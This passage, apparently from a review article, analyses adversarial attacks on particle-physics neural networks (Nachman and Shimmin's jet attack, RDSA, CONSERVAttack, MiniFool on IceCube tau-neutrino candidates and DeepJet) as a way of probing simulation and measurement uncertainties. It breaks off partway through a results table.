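The particle network under attack still outperforms the four-feature network without an attack, so these results give no reason to choose the simpler network for its sensitivity alone. The attack is harmful because the analysts would believe their factor is 2.5 when it is 1.9, which would make their exclusions too strong.

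Experiments often measure how efficiently a network selects real jets from known particles and correct the simulation to match. Many searches have this safeguard, but this simplified one did not. Real Z-boson jets could reveal a 25% loss of this kind if analysts could isolate enough of them. Experiments cannot make the same measurement for jets from an undiscovered particle, as the ATLAS Collaboration notes in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024).

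### Stopping the training early

Nachman and Shimmin also tested versions of the particle network whose training they had stopped early. These were less vulnerable to the attack, and vulnerability tended to grow with further training. A version trained only until it matched the four-feature network's performance was almost immune.

They suggest that a network first learns large, stable patterns, such as those physicists have built into features like mass. To do better than those features, it must also use finer patterns, which small changes can more easily disrupt. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. The result also complicates the idea that physics-designed features make a network safe, because at the same level of performance, the undertrained particle network lost almost nothing, while the four-feature network lost about 15%.

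The trend warrants caution for two reasons. Some networks did not follow it, which Nachman and Shimmin attribute to the random starting weights. They also do not specify whether they trained a new attacking network for each undertrained classifier. If they reused one built for the fully trained classifier, some of the apparent immunity may be due to the attack not transferring well.

Stein and colleagues avoided this second problem in their study of bottom, charm and light jets. They saved their network after each pass through the training data and made new altered jets for every saved version. As training continued, the network performed better on ordinary jets but worse on altered ones. It was most robust after only a few passes. Their attack was a single FGSM step, so the trend does not depend on Nachman and Shimmin's method.

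Stopping early still has a drawback, because there is no reason to use particles if the network does no better than four features. Nachman and Shimmin more usefully suggest stopping somewhere in between, to keep part of the improvement while avoiding the most fragile part.

### The same trade-off without an attack

Two later studies found a similar trade-off using ordinary variations of the simulation. The ATLAS Collaboration compared six networks that recognise jets from top quarks, using a detailed simulation of its detector. When each network kept half of the top-quark jets, one that used 15 features based on physics knowledge let through one background jet in 47. A Particle Flow Network let through one in 93, and ParticleNet, which also compares neighbouring particles, let through one in 156. The collaboration then varied the particle measurements within known detector uncertainties and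 switched between models of jet formation. The networks that performed best had the largest uncertainties. The collaboration calls its uncertainty estimates approximate and unsuitable for a real analysis, but they are good enough to compare networks.

In *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging* (2025), Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou trained networks on jets simulated with Pythia and tested them on jets simulated with Herwig. More complex networks generally had a higher AUC but depended more on the choice of simulation program. They then used a large and a small Particle Flow Network to estimate the share of quark jets in a Herwig sample that was half quark jets. The estimates were 30% with the large network and 34% with the small one. After a correction for the differences between the programs, they were 52.9% ± 0.6% and 47.8% ± 1.7%, respectively.

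Gambhir and colleagues call the large network biased and the small one unbiased. In this sample, though, the two estimates miss the true value by similar amounts, and the small network counts as unbiased partly because its uncertainty is larger. Its advantage is clearer in a sample with 25% quark jets, where the corrected estimates were 30.5% for the large network and 26.8% for the small one.

### What the attack leaves open

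Nachman and Shimmin's attack could only move existing particles. It could not split one particle into two or add new low-energy ones, even though these processes are hard to simulate accurately. An attack that could make these changes might do more damage. Nachman and Shimmin also could not prove that they had found the most harmful change their own rules allowed, because training a network like g can produce a good solution that is not the best one.

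Other features of the study may exaggerate the danger. The attack had no model of how measurement errors in different particles are related, so it may have found changes that the detector could not produce. Nachman and Shimmin accept that their results would be irrelevant if a complete model of the uncertainties ruled such changes out, but no such model exists. The study also simulated the detector with Delphes, a fast program that replaces much of the detector's detailed behaviour with simple formulas. In the talk, they stressed that the study does not provide an uncertainty to assign to present-day analyses or indicate how likely any particular error is.

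The 2019 attack had to keep the mass and transverse momentum of each background jet nearly the same, which was stricter than necessary. Analysts never know the true values for an individual jet and can check only the distributions over many jets, so an attack could change individual jets a great deal as long as the changes balanced out across the sample. Nachman and Shimmin proposed applying the limits to large groups of events or whole datasets instead, and Bechtle and colleagues built an attack of that kind in 2026.

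## Attacks that leave the distributions physicists check almost unchanged

If one jet's momentum rises from 40 to 60 GeV and another's falls from 60 to 40 GeV, the histogram of momenta does not change. A German research project on AI safety in physics has produced two attacks that exploit this. The earlier one preserves marginal distributions, and the later one also preserves linear correlations.

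### Redrawing features from their own histograms

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA). The attack starts with a finely binned histogram of each feature over the whole dataset. For each event, it picks a set number of features at random and replaces each value with a random draw from that feature's histogram, so common values are drawn more often than rare ones. If the network then predicts a different class, the attack keeps the altered event. Otherwise it redraws values for the same features, up to 100 times in these tests.

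The attack needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks. Stefanopoulos and Voskou point out that their gradient attack, which won the Bonn competition, lacks this flexibility.

Because RDSA tries repeatedly, it can reach a high fooling ratio even when each try rarely works. If a single set of draws has a 3% chance of flipping an event's label, at least one of 100 sets will flip it 95% of the time. Success with RDSA therefore shows that some combination of ordinary values flips the label, but not that such combinations are common.

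Flek and colleagues tested the attack on six tasks, two of them from particle physics. One was to recognise Higgs bosons that decay into invisible particles. In the process they studied, a quark from each proton emits a W or Z boson, and the two bosons fuse into a Higgs boson. The quarks produce two jets, usually far apart, and the Higgs boson's decay leaves missing transverse momentum. The network for this task used eight features and had 210 adjustable parameters. The other task was to separate top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs, using the same 87 features as the later Bonn competition and a network with 59,263 parameters.

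To measure how far the attack had shifted a feature's distribution, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance, D_JS. Let p be the original histogram, with pₖ the fraction of events in bin k, and let q be the histogram after the attack. If m is the average of the two, then

D_JS = √( [K(p, m) + K(q, m)] / 2 ), where K(p, m) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ)

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. D_JS is 0 for identical histograms and about 0.83 for histograms that do not overlap. If a histogram has two bins that each hold half the events, moving 2% of all events from one bin to the other gives a D_JS of 0.014.

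On both physics tasks, the fooling ratio rose as the attack redrew more features. Flek and colleagues plot these ratios but do not give numerical values. The average D_JS was around 0.01. LowProFool, a gradient attack designed for tabular data, reached similar fooling ratios on the top-jet task, but its D_JS was typically two to ten times as large.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, a talk about the same work, Saala compared RDSA with PGD on the top-jet network. A χ² test comparing the single-feature distributions of the original and PGD-altered jets gave a p-value of zero at every strength tried, so chance could not explain the difference. Saala concluded that RDSA would go unnoticed in such comparisons.

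Whether the attack goes unnoticed depends on which events the analysts compare. The histograms combine signal and background, so the attack preserves the distributions of the mixture but not those of each class. Suppose a momentum exceeds 100 GeV in 80% of signal events and 20% of background events, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. Half of all events then exceed 100 GeV. If the attack redraws this feature from the combined histogram in every event, half of the new values exceed 100 GeV in both classes. The combined histogram stays the same, but the share of background events above 100 GeV rises from 20% to 50%. This change would be obvious in a control region that was almost entirely background.

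### Why a correlation check would expose the shuffling

Even in a mixed sample, redrawing features one by one breaks the relations between them. In the invisible-Higgs task, for example, the features include the combined mass of the two jets and their separation along the beam direction. The mass follows approximately from

mass² = 2p₁p₂(cosh Δη − cos Δφ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the transverse momenta of the jets, Δη is their separation along the beam direction and Δφ is the angle between them around the beam. Two jets of 100 GeV with Δη = 4 and Δφ = 90° have a combined mass of about 740 GeV. If the attack redraws Δη as 1 and leaves the mass alone, the event describes jets that would need about 420 GeV each. Both values are common when taken separately, but they rarely occur together.

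Redrawing features weakens the linear correlations that analysts check, because the correlation between two features remains only in events where the attack changes neither. If the attack redraws 10 of the 87 features in each event, a given pair is unchanged in 78% of events, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.39. If it redraws three of the eight features in the invisible-Higgs task, a pair is unchanged in only 36% of events, and the same correlation falls to 0.18. (These rough estimates ignore the fact that the attack keeps only draws that flip the label.) In a sample of 10,000 events, chance typically moves a correlation of 0.5 by less than 0.01, so analysts would notice either change. Flek and colleagues show for both physics tasks that the correlations vanish completely when RDSA redraws every feature.

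This was an advantage for Flek and colleagues, who wanted to add altered events to the training data in the hope that a network would learn to rely on correlations if the marginal distributions no longer helped. But RDSA is hard to defend as a model of simulation errors, because it changes the correlations between features and leaves their individual distributions almost unchanged. Flek and colleagues themselves observe that physicists often understand the correlations, which follow from laws such as energy conservation, better than the individual distributions.

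It can also be unclear what the correct label is after the attack. If RDSA redraws all the features of a top-quark event, nothing of the original event is left, and a network that no longer labels it as top quarks has not really made a mistake. The problem is smaller when only a few features change. Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025) won the competition's other task, which was to build a network that withstands RDSA, and describe their method in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*. They made 50 altered copies of each training event by redrawing 5 or 10 of its 87 features, and gave every copy the original label. This assumes that taking that many values from other events doesn't change the correct label. Their network was still about 72% accurate on the altered test events, compared with 88% on ordinary ones.

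### Choosing changes that cancel out

Bechtle and colleagues designed CONSERVAttack to preserve the correlations too. To measure the damage to them, they used the Frobenius norm, which treats a table of numbers as one long list and calculates its length. If Cᵢⱼ is the linear correlation between features i and j before the attack and C′ᵢⱼ is the correlation afterwards, the correlation change is

Δ_F = √( Σᵢⱼ (Cᵢⱼ − C′ᵢⱼ)² )

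With 30 features, the table has 870 entries apart from the diagonal, which is always 1. If a Δ_F of 0.2 is spread evenly over them, each correlation changes by about 0.007.

Like FGSM, CONSERVAttack uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower a feature. Instead of moving the feature by a fixed amount, it considers several candidate values in that direction, and can include the option of making no change at all. For each candidate it calculates a cost for the whole dataset,

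cost = α D_JS + β Δ_F

and prefers the candidate with the lowest cost. The constants α and β set the relative importance of the two kinds of distortion. On the Higgs data described below, α was 4 and β was 1, so a rise in D_JS counted four times as much as an equal rise in Δ_F. Further limits cap the D_JS and Δ_F that any single change may cause. The attack goes through the data ten times and, in these tests, stopped altering an event once its label had flipped.

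Since the penalty depends on the whole dataset and not on the individual event, one change can offset another. If earlier changes have left too many events in one histogram bin, moving an event out of that bin lowers the penalty. FGSM and PGD limit only how far each event may move, so thousands of small shifts in the same direction can visibly distort the distribution.

Checking so many candidates would be impractical if the attack recalculated every histogram and correlation each time. Changing one value affects only two bins of one histogram and the correlations that involve that feature. With 30 features, updating the correlations takes on the order of 30 operations, while recalculating them from scratch for 150,000 events, roughly the size of the Higgs training set, would take on the order of 135 million.

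CONSERVAttack's cost function has no term for the classifier score, so the attack can change scores freely, whereas Nachman and Shimmin's attack had to keep the scores of background jets almost the same. Analysts often compare scores as well as features, so they might notice CONSERVAttack's changes.

### Moving a ring of background into the signal area

An attack can move background events into the signal region while leaving the usual summaries almost unchanged, as an example with two features shows. Suppose eight background events lie on a ring of radius 3 around the signal, two at each of the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The attack moves four of them to the centre and one each to (3, 3), (−3, −3), (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Each feature still has the value 3 twice, −3 twice and 0 four times, and the linear correlation is still zero, but half of the background is now at the centre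 of the signal.

Bechtle and colleagues ran a more realistic version. Their signal events formed a round cluster at the centre of the plane, and their background events formed a blurred ring around it that slightly overlapped the cluster. The two features had no linear correlation in either class, but on the ring they depended on each other, because one had to be near zero when the other was at its largest. They trained a network to separate the classes and then used CONSERVAttack to alter the background events.

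The fooling ratio was 0.354. The attack moved many background events into the centre, and almost all of those that fooled the network ended up there. Many of these came from the parts of the ring nearest the axes, probably because an event at (3, 0) can reach the centre if only one feature changes, while an event on the diagonal needs both to change.

The attack did not preserve the distributions nearly as well as the eight-event example does. The histograms of both features changed visibly, although each kept its dip in the middle and a peak on either side. Bechtle and colleagues explain that with only two features to alter, each has to change a lot. The direction of the changes may be another reason. The eight-event example works only because some events move outwards to balance those that move inwards, whereas CONSERVAttack follows the gradient, which points mostly inwards for background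 events in this example.

### Results on Higgs and jet data

For a realistic test with more features, Bechtle and colleagues used data from the Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge, a public competition held in 2014. The task is to separate Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons from background. Of the 30 features, 17 are measured, such as the momentum of a lepton, and 13 are calculated from those measurements, such as masses. For the second test, the researchers used the 87-feature task of separating top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs. For each task, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and attacked each with the same settings.

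| Task | Features | Average fooling ratio | D_JS | Δ_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs challenge | 30 | 0.89 | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | 87 | 0.675 | 0.045 on average | 0.182 on average |

The D_JS in each run is an average over all the features. In the two-bin example, a D_JS of 0.02 would mean moving about 3% of events from one bin to the other, and 0.045 about 6%. No agreed threshold separates a harmless value from a suspicious one. Bechtle and colleagues relied on comparing the plots by eye. In a Higgs run with a fooling ratio of about 0.9, they found only minor changes, even in the feature with the largest D_JS.

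This attack challenges the usual checks much more seriously than RDSA does. It flipped nine out of ten labels on the Higgs data and left the correlations nearly intact, so a network can fail badly on a sample where every feature and every pairwise linear correlation looks about right.

The attack fooled the 87-feature jet network less often and moved its distributions more, even though more features generally give an attack more ways to combine small changes. More features also mean more distributions and correlations to preserve, with 3,741 pairs of features instead of 435. The two tasks differ in their networks and attack settings too, among other things, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of features.

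Both measures also fail to capture relations that hold exactly within each event. CONSERVAttack changes one value at a time, and its objective function does not require a calculated mass to match the momenta it is calculated from. The mass and momenta only have to keep roughly the same linear correlation over the whole dataset. Some of the altered Higgs events may therefore be impossible, for the same reason as some of the altered jets in Stein and colleagues' study.

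### Constraining only the control region

In another test on the Higgs data, Bechtle and colleagues imitated a real search by checking the altered events only in a control region. To define it, they searched for the single feature and threshold that best separated signal from background. The best feature was an estimate of the tau pair's mass that allows for the neutrinos that escape the detector. Events below the threshold, mostly background, became the control region. The attack had to preserve distributions and correlations only in this region, so it could make large changes to the remaining events.

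The fooling ratio was nearly 0.8 over all events, close to 1 in the signal region and noticeably lower in the control region. If half of the events were in the control region, for example, the ratio there would be about 0.6. Within the control region, D_JS was about 0.05 and Δ_F about 0.09.

The figure for the signal region is not very informative, because an attack with no limit on how much it changes an event can turn almost any signal event into a typical background event, which any network would and should classify as background. The control-region figure is more useful because it comes from events that had to pass the checks. The D_JS in the control region was more than twice as large as in most runs of the attack on the full Higgs sample, perhaps because there were fewer events whose changes could balance each other.

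The attack also has no physical model of how the two regions differ, so it cannot show how wrong a simulation could plausibly be at higher masses if it matches the control region.

### Preserving non-linear relations as well

Two features can be strongly related and still have zero linear correlation. This happens, for example, when one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other is its square. An attack might exploit relations of this kind, so Bechtle and colleagues built a version of CONSERVAttack that preserves distance correlation instead of linear correlation.

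Distance correlation measures whether events that are far apart in one feature also tend to be far apart in another. For each feature, the calculation starts with a table of the distances between every pair of events. It then subtracts the average of each row and each column and adds back the average of the whole table. If Aₖₗ and Bₖₗ are the resulting entries for events k and l in the two tables, the distance correlation R comes from

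R² = Σ AₖₗBₖₗ / √( ΣAₖₗ² · ΣBₖₗ² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of events. In the limit of a very large sample, R is zero only if the two features are completely independent. For the feature and its square, R is about 0.56.

The calculation is slow because it compares every event with every other. With 30 features and 1,000 events, testing a single candidate change takes on the order of 900 million operations, compared with about 30 for linear correlation. Bechtle and colleagues know of no shortcut like the one that makes the ordinary attack practical, so they generated only 1,000 altered events for testing and another 2,500 for training a network to recognise such events. For comparison, they ran the ordinary attack on equally small samples.

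Both attacks had much lower fooling ratios than CONSERVAttack did on the full Higgs dataset. Small samples make the attack harder because each event is a larger share of the sample. Moving one event out of 1,000 from one histogram bin to another changes each bin by 0.1% of the sample, and there are fewer other events to compensate. For the same reason, Bechtle and colleagues warn that CONSERVAttack becomes unstable when data are scarce. They also note that it needs continuous or nearly continuous features.

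Of the two small-sample attacks, the one that preserved distance correlation fooled the network substantially less often. A stricter rule should lower the success rate, but the attacks also used different step sizes and limits, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. The stricter attack still succeeded with some events, and Bechtle and colleagues conclude that the ordinary attack does not work solely by exploiting non-linear correlations.

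The stricter rule still compares features only two at a time. Suppose three features can each be high or low. An attack could change the events from always having an odd number of high features to always having an even number without breaking the rule, because every pair of features can be independent in both cases, with a distance correlation of zero.

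## Testing single events against their measurement errors

RDSA and CONSERVAttack keep a sample's histograms almost unchanged, but neither accounts for how precisely a detector measures each feature. They could change a momentum known to 2% by 50% if changes to other events balanced it. MiniFool, which Flek and colleagues published in 2025, alters one event at a time and weighs each change against the measurement error of that feature. This gives an estimate of how wrong the measurements would have to be for the network to classify that event differently.

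### What the attack minimises

Let x be the event's original features, x′ the altered ones, σᵢ the measurement error of feature i, and N the number of features. The cost of altering the event is

η = (1/N) Σᵢ ((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/σᵢ)²

Moving a momentum by 3 GeV adds 2.25 to the sum if its measurement error is 2 GeV, but only 0.09 if the error is 10 GeV.

MiniFool adds a second term for the network's response and minimises the total:

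λ = η + β(f(x′) − g)²

Here f is the network's score for the class it originally chose, g is a target score, normally 0, and β is a constant, normally 1. Lowering f far enough changes the label, but the attack does not specify the new one.

The Carlini–Wagner attack also combines the size of a change with its success, but it adjusts their relative weight until the label flips, whereas MiniFool keeps β fixed. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a flip can lower the second term by at most 1. MiniFool therefore flips the label only if it can do so with η below about 1, which means moving the features by a root-mean-square average of less than about one measurement error each.

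### The attack parameter

To measure how robust an event's label is, Flek and colleagues multiply all the measurement errors by the same number s, which they call the attack parameter:

σᵢ = s σᵢ⁰

At s = 1, the errors have their estimated values σᵢ⁰. Doubling s makes any given change four times cheaper.

Suppose an event has a score of 0.99, and lowering it to 0.1 would require moving every feature by three measurement errors. At s = 1, this change adds 9 to the first term and lowers the second by only 0.97, so the label stays the same. At s = 4, it adds only 9/16, or 0.56, to the first term, so the label flips. The label starts to flip at s ≈ 3. Repeating the attack for many values of s finds this threshold for any event. The scan doesn't use the true label, so it works on real data as well as simulation.

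Image researchers had already used the difficulty of an attack to characterise single inputs. *Attack as Defense* (2021) describes how to detect tampered images from the time or number of steps needed to attack them, assuming that robust inputs take more effort.

Measurement errors may be unlikely to flip an event's label even if MiniFool flips it at s = 1, because shifts that are each small compared with their errors can be improbable in combination. For example, if an event has 1,000 features and the attack moves each by a tenth of its error, η is only 0.01, but independent errors would push the event that far in the harmful direction less than once in 1,000 times.

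A single calibration error that affects all 1,000 features could easily move them all together. The formula for η can include such correlations through a covariance matrix, but the simple version treats each feature's error separately. Flek and colleagues later objected in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* that the simple version also permits shifts in the same direction across a whole sample.

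### Seven tau-neutrino candidates

Flek and colleagues developed MiniFool for IceCube, a neutrino telescope at the South Pole. IceCube has 5,160 light sensors on 86 vertical cables, called strings, in about a cubic kilometre of ice. A few of the neutrinos that pass through hit an atom in or near the detector, producing charged particles that give off light, which the sensors record.

Neutrinos come in three types: electron, muon and tau. The atmosphere produces very few tau neutrinos at high energies, so finding one is strong evidence that it came from distant space. When a tau neutrino hits the ice, it can produce two bursts of light, one at the collision and one where the resulting tau particle decays. In the events that IceCube selected, the tau particle typically travels only 10 to 20 metres before decaying. The strings are 125 metres apart, according to *Characterization of the Three-Flavor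 Composition of Cosmic Neutrinos with IceCube* (2025), so the two bursts can look much like the single burst from an electron neutrino.

Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues (2024), in *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube*, treated the problem as image recognition. They made three images of each event, one for the string that collected the most light and two for neighbouring strings. Each row of an image represents one of the string's 60 sensors, in order of depth, and each of the 500 columns represents 3.3 nanoseconds. A pixel's brightness shows the signal's strength, and an event has 90,000 pixels in total. One network separated tau neutrinos from single bursts, and two others separated them from different kinds of muon background.

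Abbasi and colleagues expected 6.4 tau neutrinos and 0.5 background events to pass the selection in 9.7 years of data. Seven events passed, which ruled out the hypothesis that no tau neutrinos arrive from space at a significance of 5.1 standard deviations.

Flek and colleagues used MiniFool on the network that separates tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, the most troublesome background. They assumed an error of about 10% on each pixel's value and altered only pixels that had recorded light. One of the seven candidates flipped at s = 1 and at somewhat smaller values. The other six kept scores close to 1 until s reached about 10, which corresponds to errors of about 100% per pixel. Flek and colleagues say experiments rule out errors that large.

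They then compared the candidates with simulated events that had passed the same selection. Electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically changed classification at s = 1 or below, like the one fragile candidate. Genuine tau neutrinos, like the other six candidates, needed much larger values of s.

### How large an error is plausible?

Abbasi and colleagues had already attacked the candidates themselves. They could make only one of the seven change class, and only when the average change over all pixels was at least 2.5%, which they described as well outside their estimated uncertainties. Later that year, in a talk on the same analysis, *Identifying Tau Neutrinos in IceCube*, Eller (2024) called changes of about 3% to one candidate "conceivable".

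These judgements are hard to reconcile, partly because a single percentage doesn't show whether the errors align in a harmful way. The 10% error in the MiniFool test is more generous than either judgement.

Random variations give a better idea of how often ordinary errors would change an event's classification. Abbasi and colleagues varied the recorded light within its expected uncertainties, sometimes independently for each sensor and sometimes together for a layer of ice or a whole string. In about 30 million trials on background events, the chance of an event moving into the signal region was at most 2 in 100,000. The chance of one of the seven candidates moving out was about 3 in 1,000.

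These tests could still miss a weakness that a deliberately chosen attack would find, given what Sutton and colleagues proved about random changes. They are reassuring about the kinds of error that the collaboration varied, but much less so about errors nobody has thought of.

It was also difficult to get electron neutrinos misclassified as tau neutrinos. Abbasi and colleagues attacked 634 simulated electron neutrinos, allowing errors of up to 10% per pixel, and succeeded with only one. This matters for a claimed tau neutrino detection because background events can imitate one only by moving into the signal region.

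The MiniFool test changed the brightness of pixels but not their timing. Abbasi and colleagues checked timing separately and had to shift the pixels by more than about 100 nanoseconds before candidates left the signal region. They estimated the timing uncertainty from the ice at about 20 nanoseconds over 100 metres.

### What one fragile candidate implies

If the expected background in a search is 0.5 events, the chance of getting none is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The chance of at least one is therefore 39%, so a false event among the seven would not be surprising.

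The network scores give almost the same figure. Abbasi and colleagues used each candidate's scores to estimate the probability that it was a tau neutrino, which was 0.90–0.92 for two candidates and 0.94–0.95 for the other five. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one is not a tau neutrino is between 35% and 41%.

How strongly to suspect the fragile candidate depends on how often genuine tau neutrinos are fragile too. Suppose that 80% of false candidates flip at s = 1. If 10% of genuine ones also flip, the search should produce 0.4 fragile false events and 0.64 fragile genuine ones, so a fragile candidate has a 38% chance of being false. If only 1% of genuine ones flip, that chance rises to 86%. These flip rates are invented, but they show that one flip cannot settle whether a candidate is genuine without good estimates of both rates.

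One false candidate would not invalidate the detection. The significance of 5.1 standard deviations comes from comparing the seven events with an expected background of 0.5 events, so it already accounts for the chance that a candidate is background. Removing the fragile candidate while still expecting 0.5 background events among the other six would count some of the background twice.

Checking the event with another method may not help much. *Characterization of the Three-Flavor Composition of Cosmic Neutrinos with IceCube* reports nine tau neutrino candidates that the collaboration selected by fitting two bursts to the recorded light. Such methods pick out only a small share of tau neutrinos, and the collaboration expects different methods to select largely different events, so an event's absence from another list is only weak evidence that it is not a tau neutrino.

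IceCube's data could provide a better test of MiniFool. When Abbasi and colleagues lowered the threshold of the first network from 0.99 to 0.90, 12 events passed, compared with an expected 9.4 tau neutrinos and 2.9 background events. The five additional events had an average 49% probability of being tau neutrinos. If fragile classifications indicate false candidates, about half of these five should flip easily.

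### The DeepJet stress test

To see whether the method works at a collider, Flek and colleagues also attacked DeepJet, a network CMS developed to identify the origin of jets. *Jet Flavour Classification Using DeepJet* (2020) describes the network as using many low-level measurements of a jet instead of a smaller set of designed features. According to the *HHH Whitepaper* (2024), DeepJet has 650 inputs and six output classes, and CMS used it widely in the LHC's second run.

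Flek and colleagues reduced the six classes to two, bottom-quark jets and all others. They trained the network on 10 million simulated jets, including 2 million for validation, and tested it on another million. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.932. It barely changed at s = 0.0002 but fell to 0.887 at s = 0.0003. Most of the remaining loss had occurred by s = 0.03, and the AUC was 0.752 at s = 1.

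These values of s are not comparable with IceCube's. For IceCube, s = 1 represented an estimate of the real error on each pixel. Flek and colleagues had no such estimates for DeepJet's hundreds of inputs, so they gave every input the same nominal error after rescaling, which at s = 1 was about as large as the input itself. Some inputs are particle counts or yes-or-no flags, for which a small fractional error has no physical meaning. An s of 0.0003 therefore does not mean that DeepJet fails when the detector is wrong by 0.03% of its known uncertainty.

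Flek and colleagues conclude that DeepJet is robust to changes smaller than 0.02% of the normalised inputs, but this is little reassurance because many detector measurements have far larger errors. However, the sharp drop in performance just above that level may partly reflect the arbitrary scale of the inputs. Stein and colleagues used shifts more than 100 times as large, relative to each feature's spread, to cause a comparable loss in a different jet network. This suggests that either DeepJet responds very steeply to some inputs or the two scales measure different things.

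Flek and colleagues also stopped the attack after ten steps on the full sample, because MiniFool can take a few seconds per event. At two seconds each, a million jets would take 23 days on one workstation. More steps might have degraded the classifier's performance further, so the AUC values may not reflect the worst performance possible within the assumed errors.

### Fragility as a check on purity

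In all three of their test cases, Flek and colleagues found that wrong answers were easier to change than right ones. The third case was a network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. They attacked about 200 misclassified digits and 200 correctly classified ones, and the scores of the misclassified digits fell much faster as s increased. After the attack, the network labelled about 80% of the misclassified digits correctly, even though the attack only pushed it away from its first answer. In one example, the network labelled a 9 as an 8 with almost 99% confidence before the attack and as a 9 with 83% confidence afterwards.

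One explanation is that wrongly classified events tend to lie near the decision boundary. *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019) notes that inputs near the boundary are more likely to be misclassified and easier to flip. If that were the whole explanation, MiniFool might add little to the ordinary classifier score, which often roughly indicates how close an event is to the boundary.

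The DeepJet test offers some evidence that the attack adds information beyond the network's score. Flek and colleagues chose 200 jets that the network had labelled as bottom jets with at least 87% confidence. Half of these labels were wrong. This time they allowed up to 1,000 steps so that the attack could finish, and the wrongly labelled jets still flipped more easily. However, scores above the 87% threshold still varied, and the wrong labels may have had lower scores on average, which could explain the difference. Comparing right and wrong labels with nearly identical scores would be a cleaner test.

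If the difference holds up, analysts could use it to estimate the purity of a selection, meaning the share of selected events that are truly signal. Suppose that simulation shows 80% of false events and 10% of true ones flipping at s = 1, and that 24 of 100 selected real events flip. If F of the 100 are false, then

0.8F + 0.1(100 − F) = 24

which gives F = 20, with a statistical error of about 5. The same rates applied to one flip among IceCube's seven candidates give 0.4 ± 1.2 false events. This agrees with the expected background of 0.5, but it would also agree with none or with one, so seven events are too few for a useful measurement.

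Such a check would be more valuable where classifiers often confuse event types. In IceCube, tau neutrinos are hardest to distinguish from electron neutrinos below about 100 TeV. *Ongoing Work on NuTau Classification with IceCube at the TeV scale* (Mayhew, 2026) describes a new network under development for that range.

Flek and colleagues suggest that analysts could also improve a selection by using fragility to remove doubtful events. Analysts would have to fix the limit on s before looking at the signal region, as they do for any other threshold, and measure how much genuine signal it removes. They would also need simulation to estimate how often the attack flips true and false signal events. If the simulation lacks some kind of background, the network could mistake those events for signal, and the attack could fail to flip them.

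## Attacks on whole samples within detector uncertainties

MiniFool weighs each change against the measurement error, but it handles events separately, so it may raise the same momentum variable in every event of a sample. In *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (May 2026), Flek and colleagues object that such one-sided shifts visibly distort the histograms, and that attacks that ignore measurement errors can change events in ways no detector would. Their new attack keeps every feature within its measurement error and requires the altered sample as a whole to look like the original.

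### Four requirements and one objective

Flek and colleagues set four requirements:

- Each feature must stay within its experimental uncertainty.
- The histogram of each feature must show no visible distortion.
- The shifts must have no preferred direction and must scatter around zero in a bell curve, like random measurement errors.
- Correlations between features must survive, as far as analysts can check them in practice.

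The error on feature i is a fixed fraction of its value, σᵢ = fᵢ|xᵢ|. In two of the three tests, the fraction is 2% for transverse momentum, 0.1% for angles and 0.5% for impact parameters. No feature may move by more than three standard deviations, or 3σᵢ. A jet with a transverse momentum of 60 GeV has an error of 1.2 GeV, so its momentum can move by at most 3.6 GeV. The rule makes less sense for angles. A jet at 3 radians around the beam gets an error 30 times as large as one at 0.1 radians, even though the zero point of this angle is arbitrary.

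The attack is a form of PGD. It changes the events to maximise

A = J(x′, y) − λ₁χ²(x, x′) − λ₂⟨z²⟩

where J is the classifier's loss and y the true class. The χ² term compares the histograms of each feature before and after the attack. In the last term, z = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/σᵢ is a shift measured in standard deviations, and the brackets denote an average of z² over features and events. Both λs were 0.5 in the first two tests.

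These weights favour shifts well below the limit of three standard deviations. Lowering a signal event's score from 0.52 to 0.49 flips its label but raises the loss by only 0.06. Moving every feature by half a standard deviation adds a penalty of 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13, which exceeds that gain. The flip therefore improves the objective only if the typical shift is below about a third of a standard deviation.

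The attack also shrinks each step as a feature moves away from its original value, multiplying it by exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from that value in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.01 at three. The objective has no term for correlations, so Flek and colleagues rely on small shifts to preserve them. They found the linear correlations almost unchanged.

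### Three tasks and their results

Flek and colleagues simulated collisions with Pythia and the fast detector simulator Delphes, and trained a different type of network for each of three tasks.

| Task | Network | Adjustable parameters | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | Fully connected, 12 features | about 7,000 | 100,000 events |
| Quark jets or gluon jets | Graph network, up to 50 tracks | about 100,000 | 50,000 jets |
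| Missing transverse energy above or below 60 GeV | Transformer, all charged tracks | about 400,000 | 150,000 events |

The 12 features in the first task describe two jets and a lepton and include the number of jets. A graph network links each track to its nearest neighbours, while a transformer can relate every track to every other track. Missing transverse energy is the size of the missing transverse momentum.

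The third task used separate errors of 4% for the momentum components p_x and p_z, 0.1% for p_y and 0.2% for the impact parameter. Flek and colleagues kept p_y almost fixed to avoid artificial distortions of the momentum balance. But x and y are both perpendicular to the beam, so there is no reason to expect a detector to measure p_y 40 times as precisely as p_x. With these values, a 100 GeV muon has an error of 4 GeV if it travels along x and 0.1 GeV along y.

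The attack changed the predicted class of 2–3% of events in all three tasks. The next table shows the effect on performance. Signal efficiency is measured at a fixed background rejection, the fraction of background that the selection removes.

| Task | Signal efficiency | Drop | AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
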